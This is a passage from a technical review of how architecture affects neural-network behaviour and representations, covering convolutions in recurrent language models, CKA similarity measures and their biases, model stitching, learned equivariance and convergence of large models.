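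But equal scores don't show that two components do the same job, because each could fix a different weakness and still make the other less useful. At 8 billion parameters, where GDN2's lead on the average was already small, it also keeps a one-point lead on MMLU. Testing the inference properly would require checking whether GDN2's corrections mostly concern recent tokens, and whether this changes when the model has Canon layers.

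The synthetic tests correctly predicted that GLA with Canon layers would match GDN. From the same tests, Allen-Zhu originally predicted that GDN would benefit least from Canon layers, but in the larger runs Mamba2 did. Allen-Zhu nevertheless lists the order GLA, GDN, Mamba2 as a confirmed prediction.

Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, changed one component at a time in models with about 29,000 parameters. On recall with 32 pairs, adding a short convolution raised GDN's accuracy from 51.8% to 98.3% and Mamba2's from 15.1% to 59.2%. In another recurrent model, adding a correction term like GDN's raised accuracy from 39.0% to 65.3% without a convolution, but only from 95.8% to 99.2% with one.

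This is weaker support for Allen-Zhu than it seems, because accuracy can't exceed 100% and the convolution without the correction already reaches 95.8%. The correction removes a larger share of the errors with the convolution (from 4.2% to 0.8%) than without it (from 61.0% to 34.7%). GDN without a convolution reached 87.0% at its best learning rate, so a large part of the convolution's apparent benefit came from making training easier. Mamba2 without a convolution never exceeded 17.2%.

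Okpekpe and Orvieto found almost the opposite for the original Mamba, which scored 99% on recall with its convolution and 98% without it. State size may explain the disagreement. Boesch and Wee deliberately kept the state small, and report that all their models solve the task when it is large. In Okpekpe and Orvieto's experiments, however, adding a convolution raised a one-layer transformer's score from 2% to 99%. The effect of a convolution therefore depends on what the rest of the layer can already do.

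Some newer recurrent models have no short convolution. *Mamba-3 Part 1* describes how changes to the layer made it unnecessary, and *Raven (Part-2)* calls it redundant because that model's recurrence can act as an input-dependent convolution. These choices fit the idea that a recurrence can supply local mixing, but they don't show that local mixing is all a short convolution adds.

### Weaknesses that benchmarks missed

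With Canon layers, GLA5 and GDN2 beat the transformers on the benchmark average at every size. The models ranked very differently on simple retrieval tests. Allen-Zhu wrote five sentences stating people's birth years, spread them through unrelated Wikipedia text, and asked the models for the first person's birth year.

Without the extra text, every model scored at least 99%. With 500 tokens of it, the transformers scored at least 99.5%, while the recurrent models scored as low as 72.5% at 1.3 billion parameters and between 94.9% and 98.2% at 8 billion. With 2,000 tokens, the best 8-billion-parameter recurrent model scored 68.2%, while both transformers scored above 97%.

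The states of these recurrent models are far larger than five names and dates require, so storage space is unlikely to be the problem. Allen-Zhu suggests that the models are slow to learn what to keep while reading other text. Boesch and Wee found stronger evidence for this kind of explanation in their small models. A model that scored 2.1% at finding one of four pairs among distractors reached 100% after they controlled the distance between the pairs and the question during training, with no change to the architecture. The results were still noisy, since only seven of ten seeds learned the task with this control, compared with one of ten without it.

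The other test required two steps. After reading that Ann was born in 1987 and that Bob was born in the same year as Ann, a model had to give Bob's birth year without writing out any reasoning. Each question included three birth years, so guessing would score 33.3%. Even with no extra text, only the 8-billion-parameter transformers scored more than five points away from guessing, at about 50%. They lost most of this advantage with 500 tokens of extra text.

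Because almost no model could take two reasoning steps, the experiment can't show whether Canon layers let models take twice as many, and the most striking synthetic finding remains untested in natural language. Allen-Zhu concludes that the synthetic tests detect differences that ordinary pretraining misses, at a hundredth to a thousandth of the cost per run. That may be right, but the differences matter for language models only if those models learn the skill being tested, which hasn't been shown for reasoning depth.

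### Tests by other researchers

Allen-Zhu designed the tasks and used them to develop Canon layers, so the layers' good scores on these tasks are partly a result of selection. Depo2 seems especially favourable to Canon layers because its names are long strings of a few repeated symbols, which makes combining neighbouring tokens unusually important. But Canon layers also helped on Mano, where each number is a single token, so the need to combine tokens into names can't account for all the gains.

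Sieberling, Runwal and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Short Convolutions Improve Transformers*, provide a more independent test. They added convolutions of the Canon-B type to transformers and kept RoPE in both versions. Average accuracy on six synthetic tasks designed by other researchers rose from 70.9% to 79.3%. The largest gain, from 29.8% to 50.5%, was on recall with keys and values of varying length. They also trained language models without and with the convolution, and the results are below.

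| Model | Perplexity | Task average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 300 million parameters | 19.12 / 18.66 | 47.26 / 46.86 |
| Transformer, 2 billion | 11.71 / 11.50 | 58.35 / 58.94 |
| Transformer with several expert blocks, 7 billion | 9.86 / 9.74 | 62.46 / 62.97 |
| GDN, 300 million | 18.93 / 18.75 | 46.93 / 46.76 |
| Mamba2, 300 million | 20.26 / 19.30 | 46.41 / 45.78 |

Perplexity improved in every case, so local mixing helps even when the positional encoding stays the same. Widening the feed-forward blocks of the smallest transformer added far more parameters than the convolution but lowered its perplexity only to 18.99. The task averages moved by less than a point and fell in all three of the smallest models, as might be expected given the noise at this scale. In small transformers that also normalized their queries and keys, a common choice in recent models, the convolution lowered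 perplexity only from 18.69 to 18.56. These results cover one of the four insertion points, so they don't establish how much using all four would add.

The results for the recurrent models partly support Allen-Zhu's inference. Once GDN and Mamba2 had the same kind of local mixing through the convolution, GDN's lead in perplexity fell from 1.33 to 0.55.

Sieberling and colleagues also made the convolution's weights depend on the current token. In the smallest transformer, this version lowered perplexity from 19.12 to 18.10 when it covered four tokens, and to 18.42 when it covered only the current token. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore came from rescaling each channel according to the input, much as a gate does, and the rest came from access to earlier tokens.

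## Comparing the layers of different networks

Equally accurate networks can have different representations, so researchers have to compare the layers themselves to find out whether two designs lead to similar representations. But one layer may have 256 neurons and the other 384, so the neurons can't all be paired up. Even when two networks have the same architecture, if they were trained from different starting weights, neuron 12 in one has no particular relation to neuron 12 in the other.

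The two layers can be given the same inputs. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, therefore measure how similar every pair of inputs is in each layer's representation, and then how closely those similarities match between the two layers.

### From activations to a score

X is a table of one layer's activations, with a row for each of n inputs and a column for each neuron. Y is the corresponding table for the other layer. The method first subtracts each neuron's average from its column, so that every column averages zero. The table XXᵀ contains the dot product of every pair of rows in X, which is large if the layer responds similarly to the two inputs. Both XXᵀ and YYᵀ are n × n, even if the layers have different numbers of neurons.

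Multiplying the matching entries of these two tables and adding up the results gives a number that is large when the tables agree. It also equals ‖YᵀX‖², the sum of the squared dot products between every column of X and every column of Y. Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. Dividing by the sizes of the two similarity tables gives linear centered kernel alignment (CKA):

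CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

The score is 1 if the similarity tables are identical apart from overall scale, and 0 if no neuron in one layer correlates with any neuron in the other.

Suppose two layers respond to four pictures as follows.

| Input | Layer A (two neurons) | Layer B (three neurons) |
|---|---|---|
| Photo of a cat | 3, 1 | 1, 2, 2 |
| Drawing of a cat | 3, −1 | 1, −2, −2 |
| Photo of a dog | −3, 1 | −1, 2, 2 |
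| Drawing of a dog | −3, −1 | −1, −2, −2 |

Every neuron's activation already averages zero. In layer A, the photo of the cat has dot products of 10 with itself, 8 with the drawing of the cat, −8 with the photo of the dog and −10 with the drawing of the dog. In layer B, the corresponding dot products are 9, −7, 7 and −9. Multiplying each layer A number by its layer B counterpart and adding the results gives 90 − 56 − 56 + 90 = 68. The squares add up to 328 for layer A and 260 for layer B. The other three pictures give the same totals, so CKA is 68/√(328 × 260), or about 0.23. The score is low because layer A mainly groups the pictures by animal, while layer B mainly groups them by medium.

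CKA stays the same after reordering a layer's neurons, rotating all its activation vectors together, multiplying every activation by the same positive number, or adding a constant to a neuron. Rescaling a single neuron does change it. For example, dividing layer A's first neuron by three raises the score to 0.79, even though tripling the next layer's weights for that neuron would cancel the change.

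Earlier methods, based on canonical correlation analysis, ignore every linear change to a layer's activations that a later layer could reverse. Kornblith and colleagues deliberately chose a measure that is sensitive to some of these changes. They prove that a measure that ignores all of them can't tell layers apart once the layers have at least as many neurons as there are inputs, provided the inputs' activation vectors are linearly independent. They also argue that a measure should account for scale, because training depends on it and because networks with different starting weights tend to agree on the directions in which activations vary most.

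### What the scores suggest about architecture

CKA could match the layers of one network with the corresponding layers of another that had different starting weights or a different width, a basic test that the earlier measures failed. Kornblith and colleagues also found that wider networks learn more similar representations, and that networks trained on different datasets have similar early layers but not similar late ones.

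In 2021, Nguyen and colleagues used CKA to study width and depth. They found that networks that were large relative to their training data contained a block of many consecutive layers with nearly the same representation. According to *The Platonic Defense* (2026), removing layers within such a block often changed the network's behaviour only slightly, which suggests that some of the depth was redundant. But Nguyen and colleagues later found that the block pattern arose from a few dominant inputs that shared a simple property, such as background colour. The dominant inputs varied with the starting weights. A high CKA score between two layers in a block may therefore be weak evidence of how those layers represent most images.

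Also in 2021, Raghu and colleagues compared vision transformers with ResNets, a family of convolutional networks. Early and late layers were much more alike in the transformers than in the ResNets. A ResNet also needed more layers to reach representations like those in a transformer's first few layers. This makes sense because attention can combine distant parts of an image within a single layer, while small filters have to build up their receptive fields over several. *The Platonic Defense* cites a later study that similarly found that representations changed more smoothly from layer to layer in transformers than in convolutional networks.

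*The Triangle of Similarity* (Sirikova and Chan, 2026) compared ResNets with six image transformers using 5,000 small photographs. The transformers formed a tight cluster and the ResNets a looser one, with lower similarity scores between the two families. The paper concludes that architectural family is the main predictor of similarity. This has some support, because the transformers clustered together despite having learned from different data and objectives. But the paper identifies the clusters from a chart of pairwise scores and does not measure how well training data or objective would predict the same scores. Some of the transformers were also trained on captions, while none of the convolutional networks were, so training could account for part of the gap between the families.

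Even networks with the same architecture can differ considerably. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, derived how closely the hidden layers of two identical linear networks agree when each learns from its own noisy sample. If there are α times as many training examples as input dimensions, and α is greater than 1, the correlation between what the two layers learn is

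ρ = SNR / (SNR + 1/(α − 1)),

where SNR is the strength of the signal relative to the noise. When the two are equally strong, ρ is 0.09 for α = 1.1, 0.5 for α = 2 and 0.91 for α = 11. A separate formula for α below 1 gives 0.17 at α = 0.5, so adding data can make the networks less alike before it makes them more alike. Umar and Laio found the same dip in nonlinear networks, using a measure that checks whether inputs close together in one layer are also close in the other.

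A low similarity score between two architectures is hard to interpret without knowing how similar two training runs of the same architecture are. If repeated runs of each architecture score 0.9 with one another and the two architectures score 0.4, the architecture probably matters. If repeated runs also score 0.4, the comparison provides no evidence that it does.

### Dissimilar layers with the same content

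Low similarity also doesn't mean that two layers contain different information. In *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models*, Steier (2026) compared four networks that predict the properties of crystals from their atoms. Three of them, MACE, CHGNet and SevenNet, pass messages between neighbouring atoms, and the final layers of MACE and CHGNet had a CKA above 0.8. The fourth, ORB v2, scored below 0.4 with each of the other three. Yet Steier reports that linear probes predicted some crystal properties about equally well from ORB v2 and MACE.

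Steier attributes the low scores to ORB v2 being a transformer. This is doubtful, because *Orb* (2024), which introduced this family of models, describes a message-passing network that uses attention to weight the messages. Steier also gives a high score for only one pair of message-passing networks, MACE and CHGNet, which had similar objectives and overlapping training data. So these scores are weak evidence that the type of architecture determines similarity.

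Stepurko and Laulainen (2026), in *Out-of-training properties in frozen interatomic potential embeddings are decodable*, give fuller evidence that content and similarity can differ. They compared ORB-v3, a newer Orb model, with UMA-S, whose internal vectors rotate along with the crystal. Both models receive the chemical element of every atom, which by itself makes their representations look alike. The CKA between their first layers fell from 0.862 to 0.004 when Stepurko and Laulainen subtracted the average vector for each element. The same correction lowered the CKA between the final layers from 0.617 to 0.358. After the correction, only about a quarter of an atom's ten nearest neighbours in one model's final layer were also among its ten nearest in the other's.

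Despite these differences, the two models were almost equally informative. Stepurko and Laulainen trained probes for nine crystal properties on the best layer of each model. For eight properties, including density and band gap, the scores differed by less than 0.02 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The exception was the crystal's symmetry class, where UMA-S scored 0.817 and ORB-v3 scored 0.622. The models were also trained on different data, so the low similarity and this gap may not be due to architecture.

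The example with four pictures shows how this can happen. A linear probe can read both the animal and the medium from either layer, although their CKA is only 0.23. CKA depends on how strongly each layer represents a distinction, while a probe can simply give a large weight to a weak signal. To see this in the formula, split each layer's activations into uncorrelated patterns across the inputs. If pattern u_i has strength λ_i in one layer and pattern v_j has strength μ_j in the other, then

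CKA = Σ λ_i μ_j (u_i · v_j)² / √(Σ λ_i² × Σ μ_j²).

The patterns have length one, and a pattern's strength is the sum of its squared activations. Layer A has a strength of 36 for the animal and 4 for the medium, while layer B has 4 for the animal and 32 for the medium. The numerator is 36 × 4 + 4 × 32 = 272, and the denominator is about 1,168. Each layer has most of its strength in the pattern that is weak in the other layer.

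High similarity can hide differences for the same reason. Suppose two layers both represent the animal with a strength of 400. One also represents the medium with a strength of 4, while the other represents something unrelated with the same strength. Their CKA is 0.9999, but only the first layer encodes whether a picture is a photo. As *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) notes, CKA doesn't identify which features two models share.

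Sirikova and Chan found something similar when they removed the smallest weights from trained networks. After 40% of the weights were removed, the CKA between the reduced and original networks was often still above 0.8, but accuracy had fallen much more steeply, especially in two of the transformers. A representation can keep its main structure while losing details that the output depends on.

Similarity of layers and similarity of outputs are separate questions. *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of similarity measures by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), explains that if two networks give different outputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole difference. But networks can also give similar outputs using quite different representations.

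### Bias, outliers and competing measures

CKA can be high for layers that have nothing in common. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximate formula for the score of two tables of random numbers. If both layers have P neurons and the researcher uses N inputs, it simplifies to

CKA ≈ P / (P + N + 1).

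With 1,000 inputs, unrelated layers of 100 neurons score about 0.09, layers of 1,000 neurons about 0.50 and layers of 10,000 neurons about 0.91. The score rises because random activation vectors for different inputs are almost at right angles when neurons far outnumber inputs. Both similarity tables then have large values on the diagonal, where each input is compared with itself, and small values elsewhere, so they match.

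This matters when comparing architectures because widening a layer can raise its score even if the layer learns nothing different. The usual remedy is a debiased version of CKA, which leaves out the diagonal and corrects for its absence. Murphy and colleagues tested both versions by comparing two convolutional networks with brain scans and magnetic recordings of brain activity from people looking at pictures. When they shuffled the brain data so that it no longer matched the pictures, ordinary CKA fell only slightly for the scans and not at all for the magnetic recordings. Debiased CKA was about zero for the shuffled data and slightly positive for the correctly matched scans. The same shuffle is an easy check when comparing two artificial networks.

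Debiasing doesn't remove the problem entirely. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that CKA has no unbiased estimator, so no formula applied to a limited sample can be right on average in every case. They recommend no single measure for all purposes, but show that the square of a related quantity, the centered kernel distance (CKD), does have one. It is

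CKD² = S(X, X) + S(Y, Y) − 2S(X, Y),

where S is the average product of matching entries in two similarity tables. CKA divides S(X, Y) by the sizes of the two tables, whereas CKD measures how far apart the tables are. Xiong and colleagues estimate it without bias by leaving out every term that compares an input or a neuron with itself. One drawback is that CKD depends on scale. Doubling every activation in one layer changes the distance, though not the CKA.

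They also show how many measurements the estimate needs. With M inputs and samples of N₁ and N₂ neurons from the two networks, let ε = 1/M + 1/N₁ + 1/N₂. The variance of the estimate is at most a constant times CKD² × ε + ε². With 1,000 inputs and 100 neurons from each network, ε is 0.021. Ten times as many inputs would lower it only to 0.0201, but ten times as many neurons would lower it to 0.003. Researchers can usually record every neuron in an artificial layer, so this trade-off matters mainly for brain recordings or when the recorded neurons are treated as a sample from a much wider layer.

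Neither correction prevents a few extreme inputs from dominating the score. If one of 100 inputs produces activations 100 times as large as the others in both layers, its dot product with itself is about 10,000 times as large as theirs. CKA is then close to 1 however the layers arrange the other 99 inputs. The dominant images behind Nguyen and colleagues' block pattern are an example of this, and the massive activations in language models could have the same effect. Murphy and colleagues also cite work showing that shifting the activations for some inputs can change CKA almost at will without changing what the network does. Recomputing the score without the inputs that have the largest activations would show whether a result depends on them.

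Other measures miss different things and sometimes lead to different conclusions. Sirikova and Chan also used Procrustes analysis, which rotates one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining distance. The results differed substantially from those of CKA for 4 of 21 pairs of networks. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) compared how 14 models represent 75 behaviours. Across the 91 pairs, more capable models were more alike according to representational similarity analysis (a rank correlation of 0.68), which compares the patterns of distances between items, and in which items were nearest neighbours (0.40). For CKA the correlation was −0.38, so someone using only CKA would have found no sign that capable models converge.

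### Model stitching

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's representation. A researcher takes the early layers of network A and the later layers of network B, freezes both, and trains a small layer to translate between them. If the combined network performs nearly as well as B, A's activations contain the information B's later layers need, in a form that a simple translation can recover. Because the translation is usually linear, stitching is unaffected by many of the changes in scale that affect CKA.

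Stepurko and Laulainen used a simpler version of stitching, with a probe in place of the later layers. They trained a linear probe on ORB-v3, fitted a linear map from UMA-S's activations to ORB-v3's, and gave the mapped activations to the probe. Its score changed by no more than 0.05 for any of the nine properties. In the other direction, eight properties stayed within 0.06, but the score for the symmetry class fell by 0.091. This may be because ORB-v3 contains less information about symmetry, and a linear map can't add the missing information. Stitching failed more broadly from ORB-v3's first layer, which represents only the element of each atom.

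This version shows that the two models' representations of these nine properties are largely interchangeable. ORB-v3's later layers might still be unable to predict energies and forces from UMA-S's activations, since those layers may depend on details that the probes don't use.

*NinaXander* (2026) stitches together frozen language models from different architecture families and treats CKA as supporting evidence. It also cites a comparison of transformers with Mamba. Sparse autoencoders found mostly similar features in the two, and their induction circuits had a similar structure. The circuit result is more informative about how the models work, because stitching can succeed even if two networks compute the same information in different ways.

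The translation layer can also perform part of the task itself, as a powerful probe can. One control is to stitch in early layers with random weights. If the combined network still does well, the translation layer and the later layers need little from the trained representation. To test a design hypothesis, a researcher could stitch networks that have the new component to networks that lack it, then stitch pairs of training runs that share a design. If performance drops clearly more between designs than within them, the component has probably changed the representation in a way that matters to later layers.

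## Surveys of many trained networks

Training pairs of networks that differ in one component takes a lot of computation, so most controlled comparisons cover only a few designs. But developers have released hundreds of trained networks, which researchers can measure without further training. In a survey, researchers collect many of these networks, measure one property in each and check whether architecture predicts it. A survey can cover far more designs than a controlled experiment, and its networks have the size and training that people use in practice.

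The drawback of these surveys is that the networks usually differ in training as well as architecture. A survey might cover 20 image networks and measure how much their outputs change when an image moves slightly. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Training data | Architecture | Number of networks | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small dataset | Convolutional | 8 | 6 |
| Small dataset | Transformer | 2 | 6 |
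| Large dataset | Convolutional | 2 | 2 |
| Large dataset | Transformer | 8 | 2 |

Among networks trained on the same data, the convolutional networks and the transformers have the same error. The transformers have a lower average error overall, 2.8 compared with 5.2, only because more of them were trained on the large dataset. The effects of architecture and data can be separated only because the survey includes four networks with the less common combinations of the two.

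### The Lie derivative

*The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) surveys trained networks to examine the long-standing claim that convolutional networks are equivariant to translation. When an image shifts, the features of an equivariant layer shift with it. Class scores have no position, so they should stay the same.

To measure departures from this, Gruver and colleagues shift the image by a small distance t, run the network, shift the output back by t, and calculate how fast the result changes with t. If T_t stands for a shift by t, the Lie derivative is

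Lf(x) = d/dt [T₋ₜ f(Tₜ x)] at t = 0.

Suppose a one-dimensional image has brightness h(x) at position x, and a layer multiplies brightness by position to give x·h(x). If the image is shifted by t, the layer outputs x·h(x − t). Shifting that output back gives (x + t)·h(x). This changes with t at a rate of h(x), which is the layer's Lie derivative, so the layer is not equivariant. A layer that squares the brightness gives h(x)² after the same steps for every t, so its Lie derivative is zero.

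The local equivariance error is the average squared size of the derivative over many images, divided by the number of outputs. It can also be split among layers. For a network with layers f₁ to f_N,

L(network) = Σ Jᵢ Lfᵢ,

where Lfᵢ is the error that layer i introduces and Jᵢ describes how the later layers amplify or shrink small changes in its output. If the first of two layers introduces an error of 0.2, and the second halves that error and introduces 0.1 of its own, each contributes 0.1 to the total. Contributions can also cancel, so their sizes may add up to more than the network's total error.

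### How aliasing breaks equivariance

Gruver and colleagues split the error in this way using 100 photographs. In convolutional networks, much of the error came from layers that reduce resolution and from nonlinear functions applied to each activation separately. In vision transformers and MLP-Mixers, the largest contribution came from the first step, which turns the image into patches. Normalization, feed-forward blocks and attention accounted for the rest.

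Applying the same function at every point, such as squaring, can break equivariance in a digital image, though not in a continuous one, because a digital image records brightness only at separate points. For example, suppose a row of eight pixels, joined end to end in a loop, contains a wave with three cycles: 1, −0.71, 0, 0.71, −1, 0.71, 0, −0.71. A layer squares each value. The table shows the first four outputs, and the other four repeat them.

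| Output | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Image shifted by half a pixel, if the layer were equivariant | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Image shifted by half a pixel, actual output | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The bright and dark areas have swapped places. Squaring a wave with three cycles produces a constant plus a wave with six cycles, but eight pixels can represent at most four, so the six-cycle wave has the same values at these pixels as a two-cycle wave. This is aliasing, in which a pattern too fine for the pixel grid appears as a coarser one. The coarser pattern also moves incorrectly, shifting one and a half pixels to the left when the input moves half a pixel to the right.

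After a shift of one whole pixel, the same values appear one place further along, and the output is correct. Tests that use only whole-pixel shifts therefore miss the problem.

Gruver and colleagues derive the size of the error. In one dimension, their formula becomes

(2π)² Σ Hₙ² (aₙ − n)²,

where Hₙ is the strength of the wave with n cycles and aₙ is the number of cycles it appears to have. In the example, n is 6 and aₙ is −2, with the minus sign indicating movement in the wrong direction.

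Reducing the resolution also causes aliasing, because dropping every second pixel halves the number of cycles the grid can represent. Blur-Pool, an existing remedy, removes the finest patterns before pixels are dropped. In ResNet-50, each type of layer contributed almost the same share of the error for rotation and scaling as for translation. This supports aliasing as the main cause, since convolution is designed only for translation.

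### Equivariance in 410 image classifiers

Gruver and colleagues measured translation equivariance in 410 image classifiers, including convolutional networks, transformers and designs based on multi-layer perceptrons. More accurate networks tended to be more equivariant. At equal accuracy, convolutional networks did not differ significantly from the others, and some transformers were more equivariant than convolutional networks. Rotation and shearing gave similar results, as did two other measures that used shifts of up to 10 pixels.

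Comparing networks at equal accuracy has a drawback because accuracy depends partly on architecture. If convolution makes a network more equivariant and therefore more accurate, the comparison hides some of convolution's benefit. A transformer may also need more data or better training to reach the same accuracy. The survey therefore can't show the effect of replacing convolution with attention while keeping the training the same.

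Closer comparisons within the collection give better evidence that training matters. Blur-Pool reduced ResNet-50's error, but larger models, more training data and newer training methods often reduced error by at least as much. One of these methods, mixing training images together, has no obvious connection to equivariance.

Learned equivariance was weaker on unfamiliar images. Equivariance error was higher on test images than on training images, and higher still on medical images. The gaps were similar for convolutional networks and transformers, so convolution did not seem to reduce this weakening.

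Gruver and colleagues also fine-tuned a pretrained transformer on handwritten digits rotated to every angle. It misclassified 1.14% of test digits, while six networks designed to handle rotation misclassified between 0.68% and 2.28%. On this task, training can therefore largely make up for the lack of a built-in rotation constraint, although pretraining gave the transformer an advantage.

### Later work on learned equivariance

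The survey shows that ordinary convolutional networks gain little equivariance from their design in practice, but more careful designs can do better. In *UNet-AF*, Scanvic, Barthélemy and Tachella (2026) redesigned the UNet, a convolutional network often used to restore images, so that none of its main components causes aliasing. The redesign significantly increased measured equivariance, and performance remained competitive. Their ablations suggest that each change matters.

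Normalization is one of those components. *Translation-Equivariance of Normalization Layers and Aliasing in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) lists batch normalization, instance normalization and an alias-free version of layer normalization as equivariant to continuous translations. All three divide the activations by the same number at every position. The normalization in vision transformers instead uses a separate number for each position, which can create new fine patterns. This may be why it contributed to the error that Gruver and colleagues measured.

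Training can also produce equivariance without shifted copies of the training examples. In *Loss Landscape Geometry of Partial Differential Equation Emulators* (2026), two kinds of network trained to predict how a physical system evolves had a median error under translation of about 1% or less, although neither architecture enforced full equivariance.

The Lie derivative is limited for hidden layers because researchers must specify how the features should change when the input does. In *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026) show how badly this can go wrong. They measured four point-cloud networks using a version of the local error that assumes rotation leaves the features unchanged. They also computed CKA between each network's features for the original and rotated inputs. For both measures in the table, lower values should mean more equivariance.

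| Network | Local equivariance error | 1 − CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly equivariant by design | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Perceptron trained on rotated examples | 0.370 | 0.009 |
| Perceptron trained without them | 0.641 | 0.042 |
| Untrained perceptron | 0.252 | 0.460 |

The local error ranks the exactly equivariant network last because its features rotate with the input. It ranks the untrained network first because that network's features barely respond to the input. CKA gives the expected order without having to specify how the features rotate, but it assumes that rotating the input only rotates or reflects the feature vectors. Under that assumption, a score below 1 rules out exact equivariance, but a score of 1 doesn't prove it.

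This is less of a problem for Gruver and colleagues' comparison of classifiers, because class scores should stay the same when an image shifts. CKA also failed to detect aliasing in one test, where reducing the resolution without blurring raised the equivariance error from 0.134 to 0.217 and blurring first brought it down to 0.153.

Schlesinger and colleagues also trained several ordinary architectures with and without rotated examples, using ten random seeds for each. Rotated examples made the final layer more equivariant on most tasks, though not on adding colour to grey images. Because each comparison used the same architecture, these experiments give more direct evidence that training causes equivariance than a survey can.

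### Separating architecture from training

In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), Ciernik and colleagues compared 64 vision models on 23 image datasets. They computed CKA between every pair of models on each dataset, then checked whether the pairs most alike on one dataset were also most alike on another. The correlation between two datasets averaged 0.756, so the choice of test images affects which models appear similar.

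Ciernik and colleagues grouped the models by objective, architecture, training data and size. The similarities were most consistent among self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, and least consistent between models trained on labels and models trained on captions. They were about as consistent among convolutional networks as among transformers, but slightly less consistent between the two families, which may reflect a small effect of architecture.

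The collection of models can't fully separate the effect of the objective from that of the data because, as in the invented example, some combinations are missing. Only models trained on captions used the largest datasets, and every model trained on ImageNet-21k, a large labelled dataset, had learned from labels. Models trained on the smaller ImageNet-1k had more varied objectives and didn't show the same low consistency as the ImageNet-21k group, which is some evidence that the objective matters more than the amount of data. However, Ciernik and colleagues found that less diverse training data had a noticeable effect.

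Another way to separate the causes is to compare models that differ in only one respect. *Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity* does this in a survey of how well networks predict human brain responses to images. Among copies of the same architecture, such as ResNet-50, those trained to classify varied photographs predicted the responses better than those trained to classify only faces, a difference that architecture can't explain. Deeper networks also predicted better than shallow ones, but they differed in other ways too, so depth is only one possible reason.

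Once networks have been trained, their architecture often makes little difference to how well they predict brain responses. In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues compared nine architectures with the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a region involved in recognising objects. All nine predicted its responses well after training and fitting. Fitting reweights a network's features to match brain data, which could itself hide differences between architectures.

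*Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2025) suggests why such different networks match the brain equally well. Chen and Bonner examined hundreds of thousands of dimensions (patterns of response across images) from networks with different architectures, tasks and data. The dimensions that many networks shared were also the most similar to brain responses. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of these shared dimensions had little effect on its similarity to the brain. A high brain score mostly reflects what the designs have in common, so it is weak evidence for any particular design.

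Researchers can avoid the problem of missing combinations by training the models themselves. For *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025), Meta's researchers trained a family of models, systematically varying architecture, training method and type of data. But every model was a vision transformer, so the study can't compare transformers with convolutional networks.

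### Untrained networks and the visual cortex

Random weights serve as a baseline for probes and can also isolate the contribution of architecture. ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study* describes a 2025 study in which Atlas Kazemian, Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner used them this way. They built fully connected networks, vision transformers and convolutional networks with random weights, greatly increased the number of features in the last layer, and then fitted a linear map from these features to brain responses in monkeys and humans.

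All three designs improved as they got wider, but convolutional networks improved far more. Some untrained convolutional networks predicted responses in monkey IT about as well as AlexNet, an early convolutional network, trained on ImageNet. In humans, the best untrained networks came close to trained AlexNet in early visual areas and reached about 70% of its performance in higher ones. Having more features can help a linear map fit the responses, but the number of features can't explain the gap between architectures, because the other designs did worse even with the same number.

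Kazemian and colleagues also tested which parts of the convolutional design mattered. Without ReLU, performance dropped sharply and widening the network no longer helped. Rearranging the pixels so that each filter received scattered points instead of a continuous patch also hurt performance. Neither change greatly altered the number of parameters, so the result seems to depend on combining nearby pixels nonlinearly.

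Training still matters. A simple classifier recognised scenes far less accurately with the best untrained network's features than with those of a trained AlexNet. AlexNet is also a fairly weak standard, since deeper networks predicted brain responses better in the survey of category-selective regions. In that survey, an untrained ResNet-50 did much worse than a trained one. Kazemian and colleagues' untrained networks may have done comparatively well because the researchers deliberately made them very wide.

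Kuhn et al. (2025), in *Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment*, searched for architectures that matched brain responses well, and report that the resulting networks, with random weights, matched them better than trained classifiers did. This result shows how well a random-weight network can match brain responses when brain data guide the choice of architecture.

### Do large models converge?

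If training matters more than architecture, very different models might end up with similar representations. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that as vision and language models grow, the distances between items in their representations become more alike, even though one kind learns from images and the other from text. They suggest that both kinds of model are approaching a shared statistical model of reality.

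Larger models can also appear more alike for reasons unrelated to what they learned. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two. One is the effect of width on CKA that Murphy and colleagues described. The other is that researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report only the highest score. Deeper models have more pairs of layers, so they have more chances of a high score.

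To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the inputs of one model, so that a picture no longer matches its caption, and find the highest score across all pairs of layers. They repeat this many times and set a threshold τ so that about 5% of the shuffled results exceed it. If the original score s is above τ, the corrected score is (s − τ)/(1 − τ). Otherwise, it is zero. For example, if s = 0.5 and τ = 0.4, the corrected score is 0.17.

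Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned images. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after correction. A measure of whether the models agree on each item's ten nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. Chance agreement on this measure averages about 1%, whatever the models' width. The researchers conclude that models increasingly agree on which items are close together, but not on the distances between them.

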